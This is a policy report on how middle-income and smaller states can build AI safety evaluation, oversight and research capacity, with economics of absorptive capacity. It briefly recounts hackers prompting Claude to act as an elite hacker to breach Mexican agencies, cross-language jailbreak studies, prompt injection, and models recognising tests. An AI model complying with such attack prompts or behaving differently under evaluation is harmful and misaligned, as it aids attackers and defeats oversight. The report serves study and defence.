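# How smaller and middle-income states can build credible AI safety capacity

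## What is AI safety capacity, and who has it now?

AI safety capacity is the ability to evaluate advanced AI, oversee its use and research its risks. Governments began seriously building this capacity in 2023. Most of them have to judge technology that was developed abroad and that they cannot easily inspect, because the most capable AI models come from a small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China.

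### Frontier models and where they come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry, because it has learned patterns from a very large and varied body of data. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now.

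Developers build these models in stages. They first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process that data for weeks or months. They then refine the model for particular kinds of work, which is called post-training. Finally, they combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system built around the model GPT-5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the resources for developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

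Few organisations can pay that. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is broader than "frontier" because the dataset also includes models for their historical significance or high citation rates, so the figures probably understate how concentrated the frontier is. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of the year's notable models and did not release the training code for 80 of 95.

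A state outside the frontier, then, is one where no developer of frontier models is based. France and Canada are borderline cases, because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) judged from outside estimates in July 2026 that neither company had reached the frontier. They used the threshold in a Californian law, which is 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

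The developer's location matters because training determines much of what a model can do, and every product that runs on the model inherits those capabilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's choice of training data and safety tuning determines whether a model can produce it, but offenders can produce the images wherever the model is available. A government outside the developer's country can prosecute the offender and penalise a local firm that offers the service, but it has no licence to withdraw from the developer and cannot tax it. It may not even be able to examine the model closely before release, because the developer must first grant it pre-release access. Open-weight models are easier to examine because anyone, including a government, can download their trained parameters and run them without asking permission.

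### Evaluation, oversight and research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, one might test whether a new model would help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies' own tests could not rule this out. This is hard to test because useless answers may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers asked badly. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated tries.

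Oversight concerns AI in use, and it depends on legal powers as much as on technical skill. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant starts to give bad advice after its foreign supplier updates the underlying model. Somebody has to receive the hospital's report, find out which other hospitals run the same system, and order them to suspend it. The state therefore needs a reporting channel, some record of where AI systems are running, and an authority that can give the order. It may not need people who can test a frontier model, but without them the authority will have to rely largely on the supplier's explanation.

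Research produces the methods that the other two kinds of work depend on. For example, models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A research team might look for ways to detect when a model has recognised a test. Until someone solves this problem, a reassuring evaluation result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, whoever ran the evaluation.

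### AI safety institutes

Governments have mostly placed evaluation and research in AI safety institutes, a new kind of government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The United Kingdom opened the first. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government announcement of 2 November 2023, describes how ministers turned their Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent institute after four months of building a team inside government that could evaluate frontier models. The launch took place at a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety. The British institute, which renamed itself the AI Security Institute in early 2025, says that eleven countries and the leading developers also agreed there to work together on safety evaluations.

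Other governments quickly copied the idea. The United States announced its own institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*. Canada and the European Union came next. South Korea and Singapore presented theirs at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* lists similar announcements from Australia, France and Kenya. Kenya was the only middle-income country among them. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network of institutes.

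IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank study, describes what the British, American and Japanese bodies had in common. All three were technical institutions within government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than for AI in general, and none had regulatory powers. Later bodies fit this description less well. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* notes that the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act and that Singapore's centre has a wider scope, in which safety competes with innovation and the adoption of AI.

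IAPS also reports that critics of the first institutes thought them too narrow, too likely to duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and perhaps too close to the companies they test. For a state considering founding an institute, the lack of enforcement powers may matter more than any of these criticisms. An institute like Britain's can find that a model is unsafe, but another authority has to act on the finding. A government that opens an institute and does nothing else gains evaluation and research, at best, and still has no oversight.

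### Rich, middle-income and "middle power"

States outside the frontier differ widely in wealth. The World Bank groups economies by gross national income per person, and Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current limits. Lower-middle-income economies have between $1,176 and $4,635 per person a year, upper-middle-income economies have between $4,636 and $14,375, and high-income economies have more. A middle-income state belongs to either of the two middle groups.

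Average income per person is a poor guide to what a government can spend in total. India and Jordan are both middle-income states, but India can pay for a large technical institute out of a tiny share of its budget and Jordan cannot. Singapore, a small rich state, has the money but is more likely to run short of specialists. A country's income group can also change when its means do not. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Jordan rose to the upper-middle-income group in July 2026 mainly because its statisticians raised their estimate of the size of its economy by nearly 10 per cent.

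Writers on AI policy often use the term "middle powers", which international relations scholars have never agreed how to define. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, behaviour in international organisations, or whether a state calls itself a middle power. In AI policy, the analyst Anton Leicht applies the term to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out states whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria. They include any jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has some influence over how models are deployed. Their definition suits a study of lawmaking, but it is less helpful for working out what a state can afford to build, because it groups Kenya with Canada. Income and size are better guides for that purpose.

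### The 24-country assessment of November 2026

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is the most direct recent comparison of countries' AI safety capacity. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, presented it at the conference's summit in Wuzhen, according to People's Daily's *开源开放 共建共享* (2026).

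The assessment's sponsor, the World Internet Conference, has an interest in the subject. It describes itself as an international organisation based in Beijing, and lists China's internet registry, its national computer emergency centre, Alibaba and Tencent among its 2022 founders (World Internet Conference, 2026). China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the opening of the 2026 summit, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme with Zeng, and contributors came from bodies such as the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's own staff. Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei also contributed, and China is one of the 24 countries assessed. These ties are less troubling because the assessment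 does not rank countries or give overall scores, and its appendix prints the criteria, so a sceptic can check the same documents.

The framework has six dimensions:

- institutions, meaning laws, regulators and the resources to run them
- technical safety, which includes research and evaluation
- verification that safety commitments are kept, together with incident reporting
- monitoring of risks and the response when something goes wrong
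- accountability, which covers responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation with other countries, capacity building and public participation

These are divided into 22 indicators, which are divided in turn into 130 yes-or-no questions. The researchers answered them using only public information as of 31 August 2026, mainly laws, official announcements, standards catalogues and institutions' websites. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. For example, one indicator covers red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave. A country gets a C if its institutions have only published official guidance on testing. It gets a B if there are also published red-team results for a specific model, and an A if there are also published results for a whole system or an AI agent.

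The World Internet Conference treats the top two tiers as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". The share of countries in those tiers varies widely by indicator.

| Indicator (abridged) | Share of the 24 countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Monitoring of risk signals | about two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | more than half |
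| Coordination between agencies | more than half |
| Participation in international mechanisms | more than half |
| Safety research | nearly half |
| Independent verification | more than 40% |
| Incident response and review | about 40% |
| Red teaming and system-level testing | fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | about a quarter |
| Control over deployment | about a fifth |

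Countries are further ahead on rules and institutions than on practical work. In roughly three out of four countries, the public record shows no stable arrangement through which the hospital with the faulty triage assistant could report what had happened. Monitoring is practical work and ranks near the top of the table, but the questions under that heading cover official responsibilities, risk inventories, periodic reports and warnings, most of which an agency can satisfy by publishing documents. Verification ranks in the middle partly because of similar questions about certification schemes and the certificates that domestic organisations hold. Schwab and colleagues, who separately mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, found a comparable gap in the law, with many provisions but few binding ones.

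Public documents are much better evidence that a test took place than that it was any good. A single red-team study from a university earns the same "yes" as a standing government team that tests every major release. Because the criteria cover "domestic institutions", a country can also get credit for tests that its companies run on their own products. A "no" is just as hard to interpret, because it means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, and a government that keeps its test results secret will look like one that has none. The World Internet Conference acknowledges this. It also chose the 24 countries partly for the availability of public information, which probably leaves out many of the states with the least to show. To its credit, it asked for records of enforcement, incident response or exercises, and did not accept the adoption of a rule as proof that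 anybody had applied it.

The 13 high-income countries are well ahead overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries have made progress on institutions and risk monitoring but are weaker on accountability and international coordination. Egypt, Ethiopia and India, which make up the last income group, are at about the same overall level as the upper-middle-income countries but have more pronounced weaknesses in accountability and in technical safety and evaluation.

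This is not enough evidence to conclude that income stops mattering below the high-income line. With three countries and four indicators, the group's result for technical safety and evaluation rests on twelve judgements, so changing one moves it by eight percentage points. Viet Nam would have been in the poorer group under the previous year's classification. The averages also include the two countries where most frontier models originate, with the United States among the 13 and China among the eight. They combine Singapore with Germany, so they can't be used to tell how small rich states are doing.

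The World Internet Conference suggests that the lowest-income countries start with institution building, international participation and knowledge sharing. The first two are close to what most of the 24 countries already do best, and a government could do all three without employing anyone who can test a model.

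## Why would a state with no frontier developer need its own capacity?

A government that follows the World Internet Conference's advice and hires nobody who can test a model may be making a sensible choice. Testers are scarce and expensive, and Britain's institute already tests the same models that people use in Nairobi. Anyone who argues that such a government should pay for its own team has to show what the government would otherwise fail to learn and what it could do with that information.

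### Harms that arrive from abroad

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group of hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help them break into nine Mexican government agencies. They took 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. There are more identity and tax records than people in Mexico, so the total presumably includes companies, former taxpayers or duplicates. The hackers wrote their prompts in Spanish. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), they told Claude to act as an elite hacker, find weak points in government networks and write programs to exploit them.

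AI-assisted attackers have also targeted countries other than Mexico. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* reports that a group called CyberCartel used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI to automate attacks on more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. India's computer emergency team has warned that AI-assisted attackers are triggering unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

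These cases are good evidence that the damage does not stay in the developer's country, but weaker evidence that other states need to test models. A Mexican institute testing Claude in November 2025 might have warned that the model could help someone break into a network, but the tax authority would still have had to secure its own network. Testing could have helped the government set priorities by showing which attacks had become easier and which agencies they threatened. A state also needs people who can reconstruct an attack afterwards. In the Mexican case, the detailed public account came from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup.

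### Safeguards in other languages

Developers do much of their safety work in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hausa. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten African languages. An AI model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, each with two harmless and two harmful requests, and native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. The resulting dataset has about 2,000 requests per language, each with an English version. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, graded a sample of the answers. The scores below are out of 100.

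| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is about two points for the best model and 44 for the worst. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would therefore make a weak model look safe. The results call for some caution because an OpenAI model graded another OpenAI model, although the team had people check a sample of the grades.

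Other researchers have found smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. In a joint test by the International Network, the group that links the safety institutes, safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than those in English (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared jailbreaks across languages and found that English was the least safe overall, although GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

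*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from Korea's AI Safety Institute and the American company Scale AI, helps to explain the disagreement. The team gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean. When the prompts contained jailbreaks, the answers were less harmful in Korean, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The team suspects that this was partly because the prompts' writers had refined their jailbreaks against American models in English, and translation made them less effective. When the team removed the jailbreaks and asked directly, the closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average, while the five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often, by 6 points.

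Some of the more alarming figures need discounting. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten mostly older models in 12 South Asian languages and found that a prompt got the same safety verdict in all 12 only 12.8 per cent of the time. But it also used a model as the judge, and requiring the same verdict in all 12 languages is a very strict standard. If a judge mislabelled one answer in ten at random, a model that behaved identically in every language would get a unanimous verdict only about 28 per cent of the time.

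English test results are a fair guide to how the best commercial models behave in other languages, but a poor guide for small open-weight models, which a ministry or local startup with little money is more likely to run. Checking need not cost much. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for unsafe requests that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. They worked through universities and Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, with money from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. A state could pay its universities for this knowledge without founding an institute.

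### Taking someone else's word

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on hackers' attempts to misuse its models. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the report analysed several campaigns in depth and listed technical traces that security teams can search for, but gave no broader figures for the scale of misuse. A central bank in Latin America can look for those traces in its own network, but it cannot tell from the report whether Anthropic catches most such attacks or only a few.

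A state could instead turn to foreign governments for advice, but they have interests of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how an American export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users for a time. If a hospital has to replace its model at short notice, perhaps with a Chinese open-weight one, somebody has to judge whether the substitute is safe enough. The American government may not be the best adviser on that choice, and the Chinese government isn't either.

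A more ambitious argument is that a neutral state could test models that the United States and China will not let each other inspect. If the two agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would want proof of the other's compliance from someone the other did not control. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, lists independent evaluation and neutral verification among the roles open to middle powers. South Korea already plans to become a third-party evaluator.

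Neutrality may be harder to acquire than technical skill. Eight of the ten countries that Astralis Foundation names as examples are treaty allies of the United States. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The draft says recipients cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters obtained the draft but could not establish whether the department would send it. Still, China would have reason to doubt a tester that had accepted such terms. The role also requires great technical skill and an agreement to verify, so for now it gives a few rich states a reason to prepare, but gives Ghana or Peru very little reason to do so.

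### Little hold over the developers

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht thinks that safety advocates have tried to use middle powers to change what American and Chinese developers do, and that this does not work. His main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed repeatedly. He expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the American government for help. He also argues that Europe's earlier privacy law spread abroad partly because few politicians were paying attention, and that they now pay attention to AI.

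Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. In the United States, it makes safety look like a foreign imposition. At home, advocates end up asking a government to use its limited bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. He would have advocates work instead on defences against misuse, the effects of income moving from local workers to American AI companies, and preventing conflict between states. He expects misuse to hit middle powers early, because their governments are less prepared and criminals will see their richer populations as worth attacking.

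Much of this is persuasive, but the argument is about influence and doesn't apply to a good deal of testing. A finance ministry that wants to protect its banks has to know what a criminal can do with today's models. Finding out requires evaluation but not pre-release access, because criminals mostly use what they can buy or download. If Leicht is right, these states should drop plans for an institute whose main purpose is to get developers to change their models before launch. His own position may be less restrictive than that, since he advises the Astralis Foundation programme, which also funds work on building and using leverage.

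### Results from abroad

Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on where it is tested. A small state that repeated a British test would probably do it worse, using staff who could have done other work. Reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment in reaching its own decision, seems well suited to such tests.

It is hard to find anyone who accepts this argument in full. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern come close in *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They think that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most purposes, and that Canada should draw on Britain's testing expertise to save money and avoid duplication. Yet they also want Canadian institutions to contribute their own people and resources, and they propose higher pay to recruit engineers into the Canadian government.

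A regulator that relies on another regulator's test results still has to decide whether they apply to the products sold in its own country. A published result covers one version of a model, tested with particular prompts and tools, usually in a particular language. A local company may sell a later version with different instructions and weaker filters. If the testers found nothing dangerous, the regulator also has to judge whether their elicitation was good enough to have found it.

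### The systems already in use

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) object that frontier testing examines the wrong systems. Governments in Latin America, Africa and Asia already use algorithms in welfare, health care and child protection. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. For most of them, there is little public information about whether they are still running or how well they work. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years.

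An unpublished audit by the organisation Eticas shows what problems can go unnoticed. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk in a Latin American country. The system's headline result was 0.94 on a measure of ranking ability, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, the model missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities did separate from their families. It was built to predict separation because that was the easiest outcome to predict, although many children suffer serious abuses without being separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom its developers had left out of the training data.

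No test of a frontier model would have revealed any of this. Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate the gap when they claim that none of the new institutes is designed to look at systems in use, since Singapore's has a wider scope than frontier safety. They think the gap exists because skills develop where someone pays for them, and nobody with power over these systems has to pay for an audit. Brazil's AI plan, for example, allocates less than 0.5% of about $4.25 billion to oversight. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and loans. Eticas, which carries out such evaluations, would gain from this rule. Because demand alone could send the work to outside firms, Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the regions themselves must build and hold the skills.

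This critique is hard to answer for a poor state choosing its first few evaluators. A statistician with access to the welfare records will probably prevent more harm than a colleague who repeats British tests. But the two jobs are starting to overlap. Eticas also assessed a language-model system that advises farmers in Kenya and India. Its developers had checked the answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model reads. An evaluator needs to know how language models fail in order to check for this weakness. Auditing welfare software also would not have protected Mexico's tax records.

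Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings commentary, that safety helps adoption. Ministers may still worry that all this checking will slow the spread of a technology their economies need. But Kenyans took up the mobile payment service M-PESA, they say, because its security and institutional backing reassured them. They blame neglect of local risks for the failure of the Bataan nuclear plant, on which the Philippines spent over $2 billion and which never operated. A ransomware attack in 2022 cost Costa Rica about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP.

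These are analogies, and M-PESA may have spread for other reasons. One of their figures is certainly wrong. They put the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at 10 per cent of GDP, or $4.12 billion, which would make the whole continent's economy smaller than Kenya's. Tests of AI itself provide better support. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English, which makes a product less useful as well as less fair. Eticas audited a Brazilian hospital system and found that 68 per cent of its alerts for men aged 18 to 39 were correct, but only 39 per cent of those for women of the same age. A hospital that knows this can recalibrate the system before its staff lose confidence in it.

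### What a state must find out for itself

A state can rely on others' findings about a model when they hold true everywhere, such as whether the model can write working attack code or give useful help with a pathogen. It can also adopt most of the methods and software for testing from others. Even a rich small state gains little from repeating this work unless it doubts the result or hopes to test on behalf of others.

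Some of the facts a government needs can only be gathered at home, and a foreign institute has little reason to collect them. The government has to find out for itself which of its agencies use AI, how those products behave in the country's languages, whether the scores they produce are accurate for the people being assessed, and how well its own networks would withstand an attacker with current tools. It needs statisticians, security engineers and native speakers for this work, and a legal right to see the records. Very little of the work requires access to models before release, so a middle-income state can start without a developer's permission.

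Someone at home also has to decide how far to trust test results from abroad. That person should ask which version of the model the testers used, how hard they tried to draw out its abilities, which languages they worked in and who paid them. Someone who has never run such tests probably can't judge the answers well.

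## What does research on innovation systems say about how latecomers learn?

A government that has never run a test itself but tries to judge foreign test results faces a problem that economists have studied since the 1980s. Firms and countries can often read the same journals and buy the same machines, yet some learn a great deal from knowledge produced elsewhere and others learn very little. The usual explanation is that learning from others requires some prior knowledge. Economists developed one version of this idea for whole countries and another for single organisations.

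### Innovation systems and social capability

A national innovation system is the set of firms, universities, agencies and rules through which a country creates, imports and uses knowledge. The economist Christopher Freeman popularised the term in 1987 with a book on Japan. In 1992 Bengt-Åke Lundvall centred the idea on how the makers and users of a technology learn from each other, and in 1993 Richard Nelson published a collection of studies comparing national systems. All three cared about how a country's organisations work together as well as how much research it pays for. For example, an excellent statistics department does little for a country's hospitals if the health regulator needs statisticians but can't offer a salary that graduates will accept.

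Most early studies of innovation systems described rich economies. Khan (2021), in *Absorptive capacities and economic growth in low and middle income economies*, reports that later writers paid more attention to how poorer countries imitate and spread existing technology, but objects that they never fully explained how the learning happens. Applications of the framework to AI have the same gap. Burcu Kilic's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025), written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, uses the framework to argue for domestic AI research and less dependence on large technology companies. The framework helps to identify which organisations have to cooperate, but is less help in explaining why one of them can understand a foreign result and another cannot.

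The idea of social capability came from a debate about whether it helps to start late. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that backwardness has an advantage, because a latecomer can adopt in one step what the leaders took decades to develop. Moses Abramovitz replied in 1986 that a country can use this advantage only if it has enough social capability. In Khan's summary, this means technical skills, experience of running large organisations, working banks and capital markets, honesty and trust, and a stable government that can make and enforce rules. Without such a government, an agency might fully understand a foreign audit and still be unable to make a hospital switch off a faulty system.

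Khan complains that writers on social capability rarely measured it well enough to test whether it matters. The same is true of technological capability, a related idea that Linsu Kim defined as the ability to assimilate, use, adapt and change existing technology. Kim's definition still shows that a latecomer's learning includes much work that isn't research. Economists usually cite Korea, Taiwan and Singapore as examples of latecomer learning.

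### Learning depends on what one already knows

Absorptive capacity is a narrower idea, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They explain it using the psychology of individual learning. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they already understood the underlying concepts. Other experiments suggested that brief exposure is not enough, since people who stop practising one kind of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next kind.

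An organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' knowledge. Many organisations rely on a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. Cohen and Levinthal add that a single gatekeeper works badly when a field changes quickly and nobody can predict which department will need a given finding. In that case it is better to expose a fairly wide range of staff to outside work.

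They are also sceptical about buying this capacity from outside. Consultants know the technology but not the client, and new technical staff take a long time to become useful because they don't yet know the firm either. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) similarly argues that a firm that has given up its own exploratory work may be less able to assess technology it buys through acquisitions. But it also notes that outside expertise in a firm's city can replace some of what the firm would otherwise need in-house. Firms in places without such services have to rely more on themselves, which suggests that the countries with the least capacity will find it hardest to buy more.

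### The 1989 model

A year earlier, Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had put the argument into a model of how firms decide what to spend on research and development (R&D). The core of it is one equation, which Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the knowledge a firm adds to its stock in a given period.
- M is the firm's own investment in R&D.
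- ΣMⱼ is the total R&D of the other firms in the industry.
- θ is the share of that R&D that leaks out, from 0 if the others keep everything to themselves to 1 if they keep nothing.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories.
- γ is the share of all this outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, also between 0 and 1.

A firm that does more research produces more knowledge itself and, because γ rises with M, also absorbs a larger share of everyone else's.

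Suppose the outside knowledge, meaning everything inside the brackets, totals 100. A firm that spends 1 on research and absorbs 10 per cent of that knowledge gains 1 + 10 = 11. A firm that spends 3 and absorbs 30 per cent gains 3 + 30 = 33. The second firm's two extra units of research add 2 units of knowledge directly and 20 through better absorption, so counting only the firm's own discoveries would miss most of the benefit.

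Absorption can't keep rising in proportion to spending, because a firm that absorbed a tenth of outside knowledge for each unit it spent would absorb all of it by spending 10. Cohen and Levinthal assumed diminishing returns, and Dreyfus models them as γ = 1 − e^(−M/d), where M is research spending and d is the difficulty of learning. If d is about 9.5, each extra unit of research captures a tenth of the outside knowledge the firm still lacks.

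| Own research | Share of outside knowledge absorbed | Total knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 11 |
| 3 | 27% | 30 |
| 10 | 65% | 75 |
| 30 | 96% | 126 |

On these invented numbers, a small learner does well, because the first ten units of research bring in 75 units of knowledge and the next twenty only 51. But this depends on the shape of the curve, which the model assumes, and the psychology in the 1990 paper suggests a slower start. If people carry little over to new problems until they have mastered an earlier one, a very small team may absorb almost nothing, and the return will improve only once the team passes some minimum size. A government deciding whether to hire two evaluators or ten would need to know which curve is right.

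How much a firm's own research helps it absorb outside knowledge also depends on the kind of knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal expect research to help most when the knowledge is complex, builds on earlier findings, changes quickly, is not written down or was not produced with the learner's needs in mind. If anyone can use the knowledge without special expertise, the firm's own research does not help it absorb that knowledge.

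Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that in the 1989 model, a firm's own research always becomes more useful for absorbing outside knowledge as learning gets harder. This cannot be right when the knowledge is nearly impossible to absorb. In their more general model, the benefit first rises with difficulty and later falls. They also object that the share of knowledge a firm absorbs in the 1989 model does not depend on how much there is to absorb. A laboratory with three researchers would absorb the same fraction of ten thousand papers as of ten, which overstates how much small teams can absorb in a field that publishes as much as AI does.

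### Falling behind

Because learning is cumulative, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. Without enough absorptive capacity, the firm doesn't recognise the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to invest. If it notices later, catching up costs more than keeping up would have, because it has missed the intermediate steps.

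Writing in 2015, Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, extended the argument to countries. In the simple model they use, productivity grows in two ways, through a country's own innovation and through imitation of the leaders. Imitation contributes

m × (1/a − 1)

where a is the country's productivity as a fraction of the leaders' and m is how intensively it imitates. Suppose m is 0.02. A country at 80 per cent of the leaders' productivity gains half a percentage point of growth a year from imitation, while a country at 25 per cent gains six points. This is Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness.

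But m may be lower in countries that are further behind. In one model Aghion and Jaravel describe, the further a country is from the frontier, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up. If the poorer country's m is only 0.002, imitation adds 0.6 points a year, and the country will fall further behind unless it innovates a good deal itself or the leaders hardly grow. Aghion and Jaravel expect countries to divide roughly into two groups, one that keeps up and one that does not. They doubt that markets will fix this, because having more to learn from may not give a firm with very little absorptive capacity any more incentive to learn.

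The kind of training also matters. Aghion and Jaravel cite a comparison of American states which found that research education did more for growth in states near the productivity frontier, while two-year colleges did more in states further behind. Nearly 40 per cent of the effect came from skilled people moving to the more advanced states. Moving between countries is harder than moving between American states, so the figure may not apply internationally. Still, a middle-income country that funds doctorates in machine learning but has no jobs for the graduates should expect many of them to leave.

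### Evidence from firms and industries

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorption directly, so they tested whether R&D spending varied as their model predicted. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where there is more to learn and where learning is harder. The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms between 1975 and 1977. In a separate survey, R&D managers had rated on a seven-point scale how relevant eleven sciences were to their line of business. Basic sciences such as physics are less tailored to a firm's needs than applied ones such as metallurgy, so learning from them should require more of the firm's own research.

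The results fitted the prediction. Where managers rated a basic science one point higher, R&D spending was higher by about 0.19 per cent of sales. For an applied science, it was lower by about 0.08 per cent of sales. Computer science was the exception. Cohen and Levinthal had classed it as applied, but its result was more like that of a basic science. They suggest that this was because the field was advancing so quickly that firms needed to do more research of their own to keep up.

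Some evidence also suggested that knowledge leaks can encourage research. Economists had traditionally expected the opposite, since a firm has less reason to invest if its competitors will benefit. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industry groups that Cohen and Levinthal could examine separately, firms spent more on research where knowledge leaked more easily, although the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods. All of this evidence is about how managers spent money, and they may have mistakenly believed that research would help them learn.

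Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, came closer to measuring learning itself by studying productivity growth in industries across twelve members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that R&D was important both for innovation and for catching up with the technological leaders. Workforce skills also played a major part in productivity growth, and trade a small one. Aghion and Jaravel conclude from this work that economists who ignore learning will greatly underestimate R&D's value to society.

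Other results are less encouraging. Ugur statistically combined earlier estimates in *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries* and found small returns to R&D, with no significant evidence that they are higher for society than for the firm that does the research. If firms were absorbing a lot of one another's knowledge, the returns to society should be clearly higher. Ugur also urges caution in interpreting the estimates. R&D seems to help industries in rich countries learn, but the size of the effect is too uncertain to base a budget on.

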